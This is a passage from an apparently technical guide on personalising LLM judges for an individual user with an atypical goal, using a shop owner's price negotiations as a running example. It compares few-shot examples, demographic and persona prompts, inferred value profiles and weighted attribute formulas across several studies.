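Four or five well-chosen examples are a sensible start. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4o changed 19.5% of its default choices after one example, about 39% after five and 40% after ten. Qwen2-72B did worse with ten examples (18.7%) than with five (28.3%). The PersonaJudge results also showed only a small gain beyond four examples. Models learned reversed labels more slowly than ordinary ones, so more examples may be worth trying if the owner's verdicts sharply contradict the default, but only if departure accuracy on the test pairs keeps rising.

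Extra examples also require more computation, because the judge has to process them again for every outcome it scores. Eight transcripts of 1,000 words each add 8,000 words to the prompt for every verdict, and training a policy may need many thousands of verdicts. The negotiations that GPT-3 judged were short lists of proposals, so the prompt stayed manageable. For the shop owner, a price and a two-line summary may be enough, as long as the summary includes whatever decided the verdict. Another option is to condense the examples into a description of what the owner values.

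Krishna Kumar notes that earlier work found that models lean toward the label most common in the examples and toward the most recent one. The owner should therefore balance how often A and B win and avoid ending with several wins for the same side. Running the judge with the examples in two or three orders shows whether the order affects the verdict. He and his colleagues used only one random draw of examples for each annotator and set-up, so some of the differences they measured may come from the particular draw.

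A useful reason states what decided the case and would let a stranger predict the owner's next verdict. "The supplier should come out slightly ahead" applies to deals the judge hasn't seen, while "$920 felt better" adds nothing to the label. Few owners will want to talk for five minutes about each deal. GPT-3 did well with reasons of a sentence or two, though none of these studies compared short reasons with long ones. People also explain their choices after the fact, so a stated reason may not be what drove the choice. If the owner's reasons predict the wrong winner on other labelled pairs, either the reasons or the labels should be rechecked.

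The judge's own mistakes can supply more examples. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, by Cho, Sharma and colleagues, used a similar method to write in a user's style, with fewer than ten examples per user. It added the model's failed attempts to the prompt, with explanations of what was wrong. For a judge, the owner could run the current prompt on the remaining pool, pick a wrong verdict, and add that pair to the prompt with the right choice and a reason. If the list of corrections gets long, the owner has usually found a rule and should write it into the rubric.

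Sometimes examples don't help. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, judges were no better at predicting whether people would like a research assistant's output with three or six examples than with none. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that a few human labels were more useful for correcting a judge's scores statistically than as examples in its prompt. Statistical correction works well for a judge that is too harsh or too lenient. But if it only rescales the scores, a judge that ranks the $870 deal above the $920 deal will still do so.

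## Describing the user by group, persona or values

A description of a user may take two lines, while eight past deals the user chose between can fill a judge's prompt. But the description only identifies whom the judge is scoring for and lacks a rubric's instructions on how to score a deal.

The more a description includes about the individual user, the less the judge has to guess. Demographic labels such as age and race give the least information. A persona adds some biography, and a list of values and tastes adds what the user cares about. A language model can also infer a profile from the user's past choices.

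### Demographic labels

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether telling a judge to answer as a member of some group brings its ratings closer to that group's. Their 23 open-weight judges, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, rated how polite workplace emails were, how intimate tweets were and how offensive Reddit comments were on five-point scales. They compared these ratings with 43,402 ratings from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education they knew.

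Members of a group disagree with each other, so the study compares whole distributions of ratings. Let p be the judge's probabilities for the five points and q the shares of the group that chose each point. The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least work it takes to turn p into q, counting each bit of probability times the number of points it moves. The score is

s = 1 − EMD/(K − 1),

where K is the number of points on the scale. A perfect match scores 1, and a judge that puts everything on the opposite end of the scale from the group scores 0. The effect of conditioning, Δs, is the score with the profile minus the score without it, which corresponds to the gain defined earlier.

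One of the Reddit comments was angry about men who make laws on women's bodies. Four men and four women rated it on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". Two of the men chose the second point and two the middle. Two of the women chose "not offensive at all", one the middle and one "very offensive". The two groups have the same average, so comparing averages would have missed the difference. Without a profile, Llama 3.1 70B put 92% of its probability on the third and fourth points. With a man's profile, its score against the men's ratings rose from 0.76 to 0.91. With a woman's profile, it put 84% on "not offensive at all", and its score against the women's ratings rose only from 0.64 to 0.67.

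Across all the texts, judges without a profile matched White annotators better than Black annotators, and college-educated annotators better than others. Adding a profile, which ought to correct this, helped five of the 12 judges with instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions and hold conversations), hurt five and made no difference to two.

The effect also depended on the group. For instruction-tuned judges, the score rose slightly for White annotators and men, and by 0.009 for White men. It fell by 0.033 for Black annotators, so judges matched Black people less well when told to answer as a Black person. Most of the harm was on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.087 is equivalent to moving 35% of the probability one point in the wrong direction.

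Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles move judges toward majority groups and away from minority groups. Their results on race and gender fit this conclusion fairly well, but their results on education do not, since profiles helped for people with a high-school education or less and hurt for people with graduate degrees.

Instruction tuning seems to be responsible. Eleven of the models were available both with and without it, and profiles helped ten of the eleven untuned versions. The average effect on the untuned versions was positive for every race, gender and education group. The models had therefore learned something true about the groups before instruction tuning interfered with their use of it. Switching to untuned models wouldn't solve the problem, because they started 0.077 behind the tuned ones and profiles raised their scores by only 0.014 on average. Using a larger judge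 wouldn't solve it either. Larger tuned judges matched people better overall, but across all 23 judges, size had almost no relationship with the effect of a profile.

### Why a profile can help or hurt by accident

A faithful profile would change a judge's ratings by as much as the group's ratings differ from the average annotator's. The tuned judges' ratings rose by more than that for both Black annotators and women. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but the profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings differed from the average by only 0.003, but the profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.039.

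On politeness, Asian annotators' ratings were 0.027 below average, but the profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.029. Upward shifts still usually improved the match on this task, because the judges' ratings had started far too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58. Almost any profile that raised the ratings would therefore have looked like a success. This is a good reason to use the control described earlier, which replaces the user's information with someone else's.

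Even a judge that reproduced a group's judgments perfectly would give the shop owner the group's usual verdict, but an owner with an atypical goal probably differs from other small-shop owners too. If the judge associates small shops with tight budgets, the label may even make it more likely to favor the $870 deal.

### Personas and how sure the judge is

Results from 2024 suggest that the gain from a longer persona can be small. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave four models, all now old, personas of real people, including details such as demographics and self-descriptions. The models had to pick which of two answers each person had given or preferred. GPT-4 did best, averaging 72.5% correct across four data sets, where guessing would score 50%.

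One data set raises that average. It asked the judge to match people with Reddit posts that gave away facts about them, and GPT-4 got 94.6% right. On the other three it averaged 65%, with 72.8% on chatbot answers, 63.5% on survey opinions and 59.1% on reactions to upsetting news stories.

The researchers blame persona sparsity, meaning that a persona often lacks the facts that matter for the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much to predict which drinks they like. A comparison with human judges supports this explanation. On 300 survey questions, GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, and the majority vote of three people who read the same personas was right 63.3% of the time. Since people did little better with the same personas, a better judge may not help much.

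Dong and colleagues also cut each persona down to its least informative feature. On survey opinions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 63% to 59%. On chatbot answers, it stayed at 73%. Most of its success on chatbot answers therefore probably came from knowing which answer people in general prefer, with the rest of the persona adding nothing. (Another model, Command R+, did lose about five points.)

The judge did better when it could report its uncertainty. The researchers asked it to rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and treated 80 as the threshold for high certainty. On survey opinions, GPT-4 was right in 80% of the 480 cases where it was highly certain and in 60% of the other 2,535. On chatbot answers, it was right in 91% of the 120 highly certain cases and in 70% of the other 871. GPT-3.5, however, was no more accurate on survey opinions when it was certain. Offering the judge a "tie" option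 worked less well than asking for its certainty because the models rarely chose it.

The shop owner could have the judge skip comparisons it is unsure about, or pass them to the owner. But high certainty doesn't show that the judge is using the persona. Given only the least informative feature, GPT-4 was highly certain about 92 chatbot comparisons and got 88% of them right, presumably because one answer was plainly better. A judge may likewise be highly certain that $870 is a better price than $920. The owner should therefore check departure accuracy among the high-certainty verdicts before relying on the judge's certainty.

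### How the wording changes the verdict

A persona's effect can depend on how the prompt presents it. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried nine formats on five models. Each prompt addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), described a third person or put the facts into a short interview. It gave the person's group in ordinary words, as a form-like label or through a title and surname.

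Interviews and surnames led to fewer stereotyped self-descriptions in all five models. When the prompt explicitly named the group, the interview format also brought the best model's survey answers slightly closer to those of the real groups, reducing the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12. Random answers score 0.25. Two of the larger models did worse than random on this measure, because they put nearly all their probability on one answer where real groups disagree.

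Occhipinti and colleagues also tried an interview format and got the opposite result. It lowered the effect of a profile by 0.020 on average for tuned judges, which made the effect negative for all 16 groups they tested. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so neither shows that interviews are better or worse in general.

The way a prompt conveys a user's identity can change a model's answers, even when the facts are identical. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of signalling a user's age, gender or race to seven models that were answering questions or giving advice. Average results were strongly correlated across cues, but the cue affected which groups got different answers. Explicit statements had stronger effects than subtler cues such as names. In one example, Gemma 3 27B answered yes to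 a health question when it had no information about the user. It answered no for all three genders when the prompt stated the gender in the form "I am", but yes for non-binary users only when the prompt used "The user is".

These models were advising users rather than judging on their behalf, but a judge processes its prompt the same way, so the owner should run the earlier paraphrase check on a persona too.

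### Stating values and tastes

A user's stated values can supply what a sparse persona leaves out, as long as they are the right ones. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 165,888 comparisons. Each simulated user had one of 18 sets of values, taken from real answers to the World Values Survey, and one of 16 combinations of style preferences covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to 24 questions, such as whether to believe in God. The answers in a pair differed in the values they supported, in style or in both, and the judge had to pick the one that suited the user.

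| What the best judge knew about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% |
| Full profile (about 200 statements on values and 4 on style) | about 75% |
| Only the statements relevant to the comparison | above 99% |

The last figure is high partly because the researchers kept only the material that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when it saw just the relevant statements, so the 24-point gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary comparisons. The gap still shows that the judges had trouble finding the few relevant lines among 200.

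In one case, a simulated user had said that God was not important in their life but also that children should learn religious faith. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly picked the answer in favour of faith, but picked the right one when it first reasoned about which values applied. When the prompt included values, this kind of reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini by 5 to 6 points and of Qwen 2.5 7B by 2 to 4 points. It didn't help the other two prompted judges. All these models are old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant statements about the user, but it is easier to leave those statements out.

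Ghate and colleagues also tested pairs in which one answer fitted the user's values but not their tastes in style, and the other did the reverse. When the prompt didn't say which should come first, all six judges favoured style, by 33 percentage points on average. They still favoured it when the prompt contained four statements about values and four about style, so the number of statements wasn't the cause. Accuracy was highest when the prompt stated the correct priority.

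A profile without priorities, like a rubric without a rule for conflicts, leaves the judge to decide which preference matters more. If the shop owner writes "wants the supplier to come out slightly ahead" and "likes short, warm messages", the judge may prefer a friendly negotiation that ends at $870 to a curt one that ends at $920.

### Inferring a value profile from past ratings

A language model can infer the values of users who can't list them. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used one model, the encoder, to read some of a person's past ratings and list values and beliefs that could explain them. A second model, the decoder, received only this list and a new item, and predicted the person's rating. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the other half, so the test used descriptions of people who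 were not in its training data.

They measured the value of a description by how much it improved these predictions. For each rating, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the person's actual answer. The usable information in a description is the fall in average loss when the decoder has the description:

I(D → Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, D).

Here X is the item, Y is the person's rating, D is the description and H is the average loss on new people. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each kind of description, and one that gets no description. For example, on a survey of American opinions, a value profile cut the loss from 0.987 to 0.870 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). This gain of 0.117 nats raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the person's actual answer from 37% to 42%.

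The results for that survey and for a set of online comments that people rated for hate speech were:

| What the decoder knew | Opinions: information (nats) | Opinions: accuracy | Hate speech: information (nats) | Hate speech: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0 | 52.0% | 0 | 70.5% |
| All demographic labels | 0.128 | 61.0% | 0.003 | 70.7% |
| Value profile | 0.117 | 60.3% | 0.060 | 74.8% |
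| Up to 32 past ratings | 0.158 | 62.3% | 0.079 | 76.3% |

Past ratings were usually the most informative, followed by value profiles and then demographics. On the four largest of the six data sets, the best profiles kept at least 70% of the usable information in the ratings. A profile of a few lines can therefore convey most of the usable information in a long list of examples.

Demographics did slightly better than profiles only on the opinion survey. But the demographic labels there included political ideology, which contributed 0.091 nats by itself, while identity labels alone contributed only 0.015. Ideology is closer to a stated value than to a fact such as age, so this result fits the general pattern that values are more informative than group membership.

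The quality of a profile depends heavily on the model that writes it. On hate speech, profiles written by Gemma 2 9B kept 18% of the usable information, compared with 33% for Gemma 2 27B and 76% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three models are old, so a current model may well do better.

A profile also needs a fair amount of data. The encoder often used dozens of ratings to write one, but the profile helped about as much as putting eight past ratings in the prompt on the opinion survey, and four to eight on hate speech. An owner with only eight labelled deals should probably keep them in the prompt as examples rather than replace them with a profile.

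Developers with many users can save effort by sharing profiles. Sorensen and colleagues picked eight profiles that together fitted the training group well, then assigned each new person the profile that best explained some of their ratings. This worked as well as individual profiles on the opinion survey, but on hate speech it gave 0.036 nats, compared with 0.060 for individual profiles. Users with atypical goals are the most likely to fit none of the eight profiles.

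These figures probably overstate how much a profile would help the shop owner. The decoder learned from thousands of other people's ratings, and prompted models without that training did worse. The figures are also averages over all items, not just departure items.

### Building a persona from a handful of choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for users with only about 5 to 15 preference pairs. With so little data, a single choice is hard to interpret, since the user may have liked the content, the tone or the length. The method generates possible reasons for the user's choices and tests them.

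1. The model sees past pairs without the user's choices, guesses which answer the user preferred and explains why. The method discards every explanation that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this up to ten times with random subsets of the pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some other choices by the same user.
2. The model writes a persona from the remaining explanations and the choices they explain.
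3. The model guesses again with the persona in its prompt. The method tries up to ten sets of past comparisons and keeps the set that works best as examples.

The judge's final prompt contains the persona and the chosen examples. The researchers tested the method on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, a study of chatbot preferences in many countries. The median user had 7 pairs on Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. The researchers kept only pairs on which several language-model judges disagreed, so all the scores are fairly low. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, they were:

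| What the prompt contained | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | not available | 53.9% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Chosen examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The margins are about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. The gain came from the examples, and adding a persona did not increase it. Personas helped a smaller judge more. With persona-writing instructions from the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B's score on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 59.2% with a persona alone, and to 61.6% with both a persona and examples.

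Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each extra preference pair, and five pairs were enough to beat the judge without user information. But stronger judges gained less reliably. With the full method, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.8 points on Chatbot Arena and gained 1.3 on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Gemini's developers may have trained it on the public Chatbot Arena data, which would make it unusually accurate there even without user information.

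An ordinary reward model reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena after training on many people's comparisons from that site, with no information about the user. So the prompted judges were often wrong about what people on the site liked in general, and some of the gain from examples may have come from correcting that rather than from learning the individual user's preferences.

The personas were only loosely tied to the people they described. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and another model judged whether each persona strongly matched that statement. It accepted 56.1% of the personas written by Llama 3.3 70B when paired with the right person and 46% to 47% of personas paired with a random person, so many personas must have been generic enough to fit almost anyone.

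Profiles did much better for Sorensen and colleagues because their encoder usually had more ratings to work from, their decoder had special training, and they didn't restrict the test to difficult pairs. The shop owner has few labels and an untrained judge, which is closer to the SynthesizeMe setup.

### Checking an inferred profile with the user

An advantage of a written profile is that the user can read it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the encoder, the model that writes the profile, may pick arbitrarily among the sets of values that fit a person's choices, and they suggest letting people edit their own profiles.

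The four badly chosen examples in the previous section show how this could help. In all four, the owner picked the cheaper deal, so an encoder given only the choices might output "prefers the lowest price". The owner would notice that mistake in seconds, but could miss it for a long time in a list of correctly labelled deals. A different set of choices might produce "is generous with money", which fits the choice of $920 over $870 but would also justify $980.

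The owner should delete anything false, then anything irrelevant to the deal, and then state which line takes priority wherever two could conflict. To test a doubtful line, the owner can remove it and rerun the judge on labelled pairs outside the final test set. If no more verdicts change than when the judge is rerun with the line kept in, the owner can leave the line out.

A user's approval doesn't prove that a profile is right, because people may accept a flattering or vague description of themselves. The edited profile still has to outperform the unconditioned judge on departure items.

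### Three descriptions of the shop owner

Suppose the judge gets no rubric or examples, only one of these descriptions:

- **Group:** "The client is 54, has a college degree and owns a small shop."
- **Persona:** "The client owns a small shop and has bought from this supplier for years. The client dislikes conflict and likes short, warm messages."
- **Values:** "The client wants the supplier to come out slightly ahead of an even split, because a supplier who feels well treated is worth about $20 a batch. The client doesn't want to give away much more than that. Price matters more than tone."

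Nobody has tested these descriptions, but the evidence above suggests what each would do.

| Description | $870 against $920 | $920 against $980 |
|---|---|---|
| Group | $870, as by default | $920, as by default |
| Persona | Uncertain, and tone may decide | Probably $920, but less surely |
| Values | $920 | $920 |

The group description contains nothing about how to treat a supplier, so the judge would most likely keep its default. Any change would come from what the judge associates with people of that age or with small shops.

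The persona partly indicates the real goal, since a long relationship is a reason to be generous. But it gives no limit, and a judge could use the dislike of conflict to justify giving in at $980. The preference for warm messages is also risky because it is the most concrete line in the description and concerns style, which judges tend to prioritize.

The third description settles both comparisons and resembles the price rule in the owner's rubric. It also gives the reason for the rule, which may help with cases the rubric doesn't cover, such as the $915 deal that requires payment on delivery. A judge told that the owner wants a contented supplier can infer that prompt payment might be worth something, but it could also infer too much and accept any term the supplier likes. The owner can reduce that risk by using the rubric's range to judge the price and the description only for terms the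 rubric omits.

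## Separating what the judge sees from how much each quality counts

A judge given a description of the user has to work out how two deals differ and decide which differences matter most. It can identify the differences correctly and still pick the wrong deal because it applies its own priorities. The owner can avoid this by asking the judge only how the deals differ, then picking the winner with a formula that uses the owner's weights.

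### The formula and an example

Suppose the owner lists three qualities: a low price, the supplier's goodwill and a quick settlement. The judge answers one question about each, such as "In which negotiation does the supplier end up more satisfied?", and never picks an overall winner. Its answers form a list of differences, d, with +1 where deal A has more of the quality, −1 where deal B has more and 0 where the judge can't tell. A second list, w, holds the weights. The probability that the user prefers A is then

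P(A) = sigmoid(b + w·d),

where w·d means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results. The constant b captures any lean toward whichever deal happens to be called A. It should be zero if a program assigns the names at random.

Let deal A be $870 after four curt messages and deal B be $920 after ten warm ones.

| Quality | Difference | Typical buyer's weight | Owner's weight |
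|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | +1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Supplier's goodwill | −1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quick settlement | +1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Probability of preferring A | | 60% | 40% |
| Choice | | A | B |

The judge's three answers are the same for both users. If the owner changes the weights later, the formula can recompute the verdicts on thousands of stored comparisons without running the judge again. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which response wins. Multiplying all the owner's weights by five would lower the probability of preferring A from 40% to 12%, but B would still win.

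The *VALUEFLOW* experiments suggest that writing the weights into the judge's prompt is unreliable. Kim and colleagues told models to express five values at once, each at a set strength from strongly positive to strongly negative. The value with the strongest positive target dominated the text, and negative targets mostly weakened a value without reversing it. The experiments tested writing rather than judging, but a judge given five weights might also follow little more than the largest.

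### Judges that agree on the qualities and disagree on the winner

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the split on 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Twenty-one judges, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, chose the better answer in each pair. They also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and warmth. Each attribute had its own prompt, run once with each order of the answers, for a total of 182.7 million calls.

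Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, or 83.6% if the two smallest judges, which usually favoured whichever answer came second, are included. For one pair of answers recommending home workouts, eleven judges preferred the answer that listed exercises, and eight preferred the one that advised seeing a doctor and a trainer. All 19 agreed that the list was more specific, and the 18 with a consistent view on insight all found the other answer more insightful.

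The 85.9% figure counts only comparisons where both judges gave the same definite answer in both orders, about 22% of the total. Agreement fell to 69.5% when using only the first answer from each judge. In a separate check on matched pairs, single answers agreed no more often on attributes (76.5%) than on the overall winner (76.7%). Judges therefore agree when a difference is clear, but often it isn't. The owner should ask each question in both orders and enter 0 when the answer changes.

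People showed a similar pattern in a small test where seven raters looked at 21 pairs that had divided the judges. Two raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on selected attributes 92.8% of the time. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so the figures don't show how common the pattern is.

To estimate how much weight each judge gave each attribute, Cao and colleagues fitted the formula to that judge's own verdicts. The formula predicted about 82% of the verdicts, and did almost as well when the researchers replaced every judge's attribute answers with the majority's. The weights still differed between judges. Gemma 4 31B weighted instruction following above correctness, while Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness.

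Differences in what judges see still matter. Replacing a judge's weights with those fitted to Qwen3.5-27B cut the formula's accuracy from 82.2% to 79.9%, while replacing its attribute answers instead of its weights cut accuracy to 73.9%. The two replacements aren't equal in size, so comparing them can't establish which difference matters more, but the results suggest that new weights won't correct every wrong verdict.

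### Fitting weights to a new standard

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute answers fixed and fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, using three quarters of the pairs for fitting and the rest for testing. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and every judge improved on average.

RM-Bench alone contributed much of the gain. Without it, the average gain was 3.99 points. Agreement fell slightly on RewardBench and by 2.35 points on JudgeBench, where many labels depend on which answer is correct. Kimi-K3, the largest judge, dropped from 93.5% to 80.5% there. A judge that already applies the right standard can lose accuracy when a simple formula replaces its overall verdict.

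The researchers also compared the formula with fine-tuning, which changes the judge's own parameters, and with a rubric. The table shows the percentage of test labels that each of four judges matched.

| Method | Labels per dataset | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Weights | 32 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
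| Weights | 64 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| Weights | 128 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 71.9 | 69.0 |
| Weights | 256 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 256 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Weights | All | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Fine-tuning | All | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Rubric with six attributes | All | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| Weights on the same six | All | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |

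With 256 labels, fitting weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges. For three of them, weights fitted to just 32 labels did better than fine-tuning on 256, although for Llama 4 Scout the weights only did less harm. With all the labels, typically about 2,000 per dataset, fine-tuning did better for three judges. A few overall verdicts probably contain enough information to set some weights but not to retrain a judge. With more data, fine-tuning can learn things that the formula can't express. The researchers ran each fine-tuning test only once, so small differences may be noise.

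The rubric used the six attributes with the largest weights. Weights on the same six attributes worked better than the rubric for three judges and equally well for the fourth. But the rubric, like the incomplete ones described earlier, didn't specify which criteria took priority when they conflicted. A rubric that did might have performed as well as the weights.

Using six attributes instead of 87 also cuts the number of calls needed to compare two answers in both orders from 174 to 12, and it kept 70% to 87% of the gain. Choosing those six required all the labels, though, so an owner with few labels would have to pick the attributes by hand.

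### What the results mean for one unusual user

The targets in these tests were datasets, not individual users with atypical goals. Nine of the 17 datasets recorded people's preferences, two recorded AI models' preferences and six were benchmarks with their own standards. Most of the human labels came from many people, so the fitted weights describe a collective standard. The study also doesn't report departure accuracy, so a gain of 5.5 points in overall agreement could come from correcting many departures or from being more consistent on ordinary cases.

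RM-Bench comes closest to testing an atypical goal, because the preferred answer in the selected pairs was always plain and the rejected one was always more elaborate. By default, Mistral Small 24B matched only 29.7% of these labels, so it usually preferred the more elaborate answer. New weights raised the match rate to 94.1%. Weights can therefore reverse a strong default preference if the target is consistent and the listed attributes capture it.

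However, the longer answer won only 3.8% of these pairs, so a rule that always picked the shorter one would have scored about 96%. The weights may reflect little more than that rule. The shop owner's badly chosen examples, described earlier, had the same flaw.

The number of labels matters more when fitting weights to one person than to a dataset. With 32 labels, the weights made two of the four judges slightly worse, and all four improved only with 128. Collecting 128 labels would take almost 16 hours at the 7.3 minutes per comparison mentioned earlier, or 32 minutes at 15 seconds each. Fitting fewer than 87 weights should require fewer labels, but Cao and colleagues didn't test a short list with few labels.

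### Aiming for the right amount

The owner's weights have a more basic problem. They correctly rank the $920 deal above the $870 one, but they wrongly rank the $980 deal above the $920 one, because it produces more goodwill. Changing the weights can't fix this. If the negotiations are equally quick, the judge gives the same answers in both comparisons, because the cheaper deal has the better price and the more expensive one has more goodwill. The formula must then choose the cheaper deal both times or the more expensive deal both times, but the owner wants the more expensive deal in the first comparison and the cheaper one in the second.

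One fix is to replace the quality "more goodwill" with "closer to $920", as in the owner's rubric. The other is to give each quality a target level and choose the outcome nearest to those targets.

Work on steerable pluralism uses the second approach. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines a steerably pluralistic model as one that faithfully reflects a chosen attribute or perspective when instructed to. People with different values can then use the same model, each steering it toward their own. Someone still has to decide which values users may choose. A developer may want to rule out hate speech, for example.

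Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, built such a method, which they call few-shot comparative regression. It works in four steps.

1. The prompt defines one attribute, such as complexity, and explains a scale from 0 to 100.
2. The prompt adds five past cases with scores based on human labels. A program picks cases similar to the new one, making sure that they cover every level of the attribute.
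3. The model scores all the candidate answers together, writing a sentence of reasoning before each score. It then repeats this for the other attributes.
4. A program compares each candidate's scores with the user's target and picks the nearest, measured by the square root of the summed squared gaps.

If the owner's target for the supplier's share of the $200 is 60, the deals at $870, $900, $920 and $980 score 35, 50, 60 and 90. Their distances from the target are 25, 10, 0 and 30, and ranking the deals by distance gives the owner's order. Unlike a plus or minus sign, these scores also show how large each difference is.

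Adams and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. One contained answers to moral questions, labelled on six moral values, and the other chatbot answers, labelled on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A choice counted as correct if its human labels were nearest to the target. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The comparison method described the target in words in the prompt.

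| Dataset and model | Target described in the prompt | Scores matched to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Moral values, Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral values, Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Chatbot answers, Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Chatbot answers, Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The method won every time, but only the last result is far above chance, and the models are old. Giving the prompted method five examples of correct choices barely changed its results, so examples alone don't explain the advantage.

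The results on extreme targets are more relevant to atypical goals. Models that weren't given a target, especially reward models, tended to pick answers that scored high on every attribute. The prompted method still had some of this bias and did poorly when the target was low on every attribute. Matching scores to the target worked about equally well at both extremes. Measuring distance with a program does not favor high scores, although the model that produces the scores might.

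The method is slow. With the smaller model, one moral question took 131 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for the prompted method. However, the developer can store the scores and match them to a new user's target with almost no extra computation.

Adams and colleagues gave every attribute equal importance and left weights for future work. The judge in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, described earlier, combines target levels with weights. The owner can do the same by multiplying each squared gap by its weight before adding the results.

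### Getting weights from the user

The quickest way to get weights is to ask the user for them. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) suggests letting people drag features into order or set their weights with sliders. It also notes that people differ greatly in how many features they comment on and which ones they focus on, so a quality a user leaves out may still matter to them.

As with rubrics, exact weights often aren't necessary. If there are three qualities and the scores record only which deal is better on each, the owner can settle every choice by saying which quality matters most, which comes second, and whether the first outweighs the other two together. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 always pick the same deal as weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. Exact weights matter more when there are more qualities or when the scores record the size of each difference.

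The other way is to infer weights from the user's choices, as Cao and colleagues did for datasets. Only pairs in which qualities conflict help to set the weights. The qualities also need to vary separately. If the more expensive deal always has the warmer messages, the fitted weights can't show whether the owner is paying for goodwill or for politeness. A few pairs with the same price but different tones would separate the two.

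Evidence is mixed on how many choices are enough. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that a small number of comparisons can set a new user's weights once the qualities are fixed, but many of its users were simulated by language models. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) combined small reward models that each specialise in a recognisable pattern. Personalisation worked well with five examples and stopped improving at around 100. Those models had already been trained on other data, so an owner starting with a hand-written list of qualities may need more examples.

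Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, combined choices with direct feedback. A language model first listed reasons why someone might prefer each option, grouped them into ten qualities, such as emotional depth for films, and scored the options on each. People then made choices. After each choice, the interface showed them what it would infer, for instance that they "like" emotional films. They could keep or delete each inference or, in another version, change it to "love" or "indifferent". The fit finds the weights w that minimise

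−Σ log sigmoid(y w·d) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖².

y is +1 if the person chose A and −1 if they chose B, and the sum measures how badly the weights fit their choices. The λ term keeps the weights from becoming extreme when there are few choices. The μ term pulls the weights toward w̄, the weights implied by the person's feedback, and a larger μ gives that feedback more influence.

In two experiments with 450 and 449 people, on moral dilemmas and films, the named qualities predicted new choices better than randomly chosen dimensions did, and people's edits improved the predictions further. These results are more relevant to the shop owner than the dataset results because the method fitted weights to individuals. The owner could use stated weights as w̄ and correct them with a few dozen choices. If the corrected weights are far from w̄, the owner may have misjudged their own priorities, or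 the list may lack a quality that matters.

### What weights can't fix

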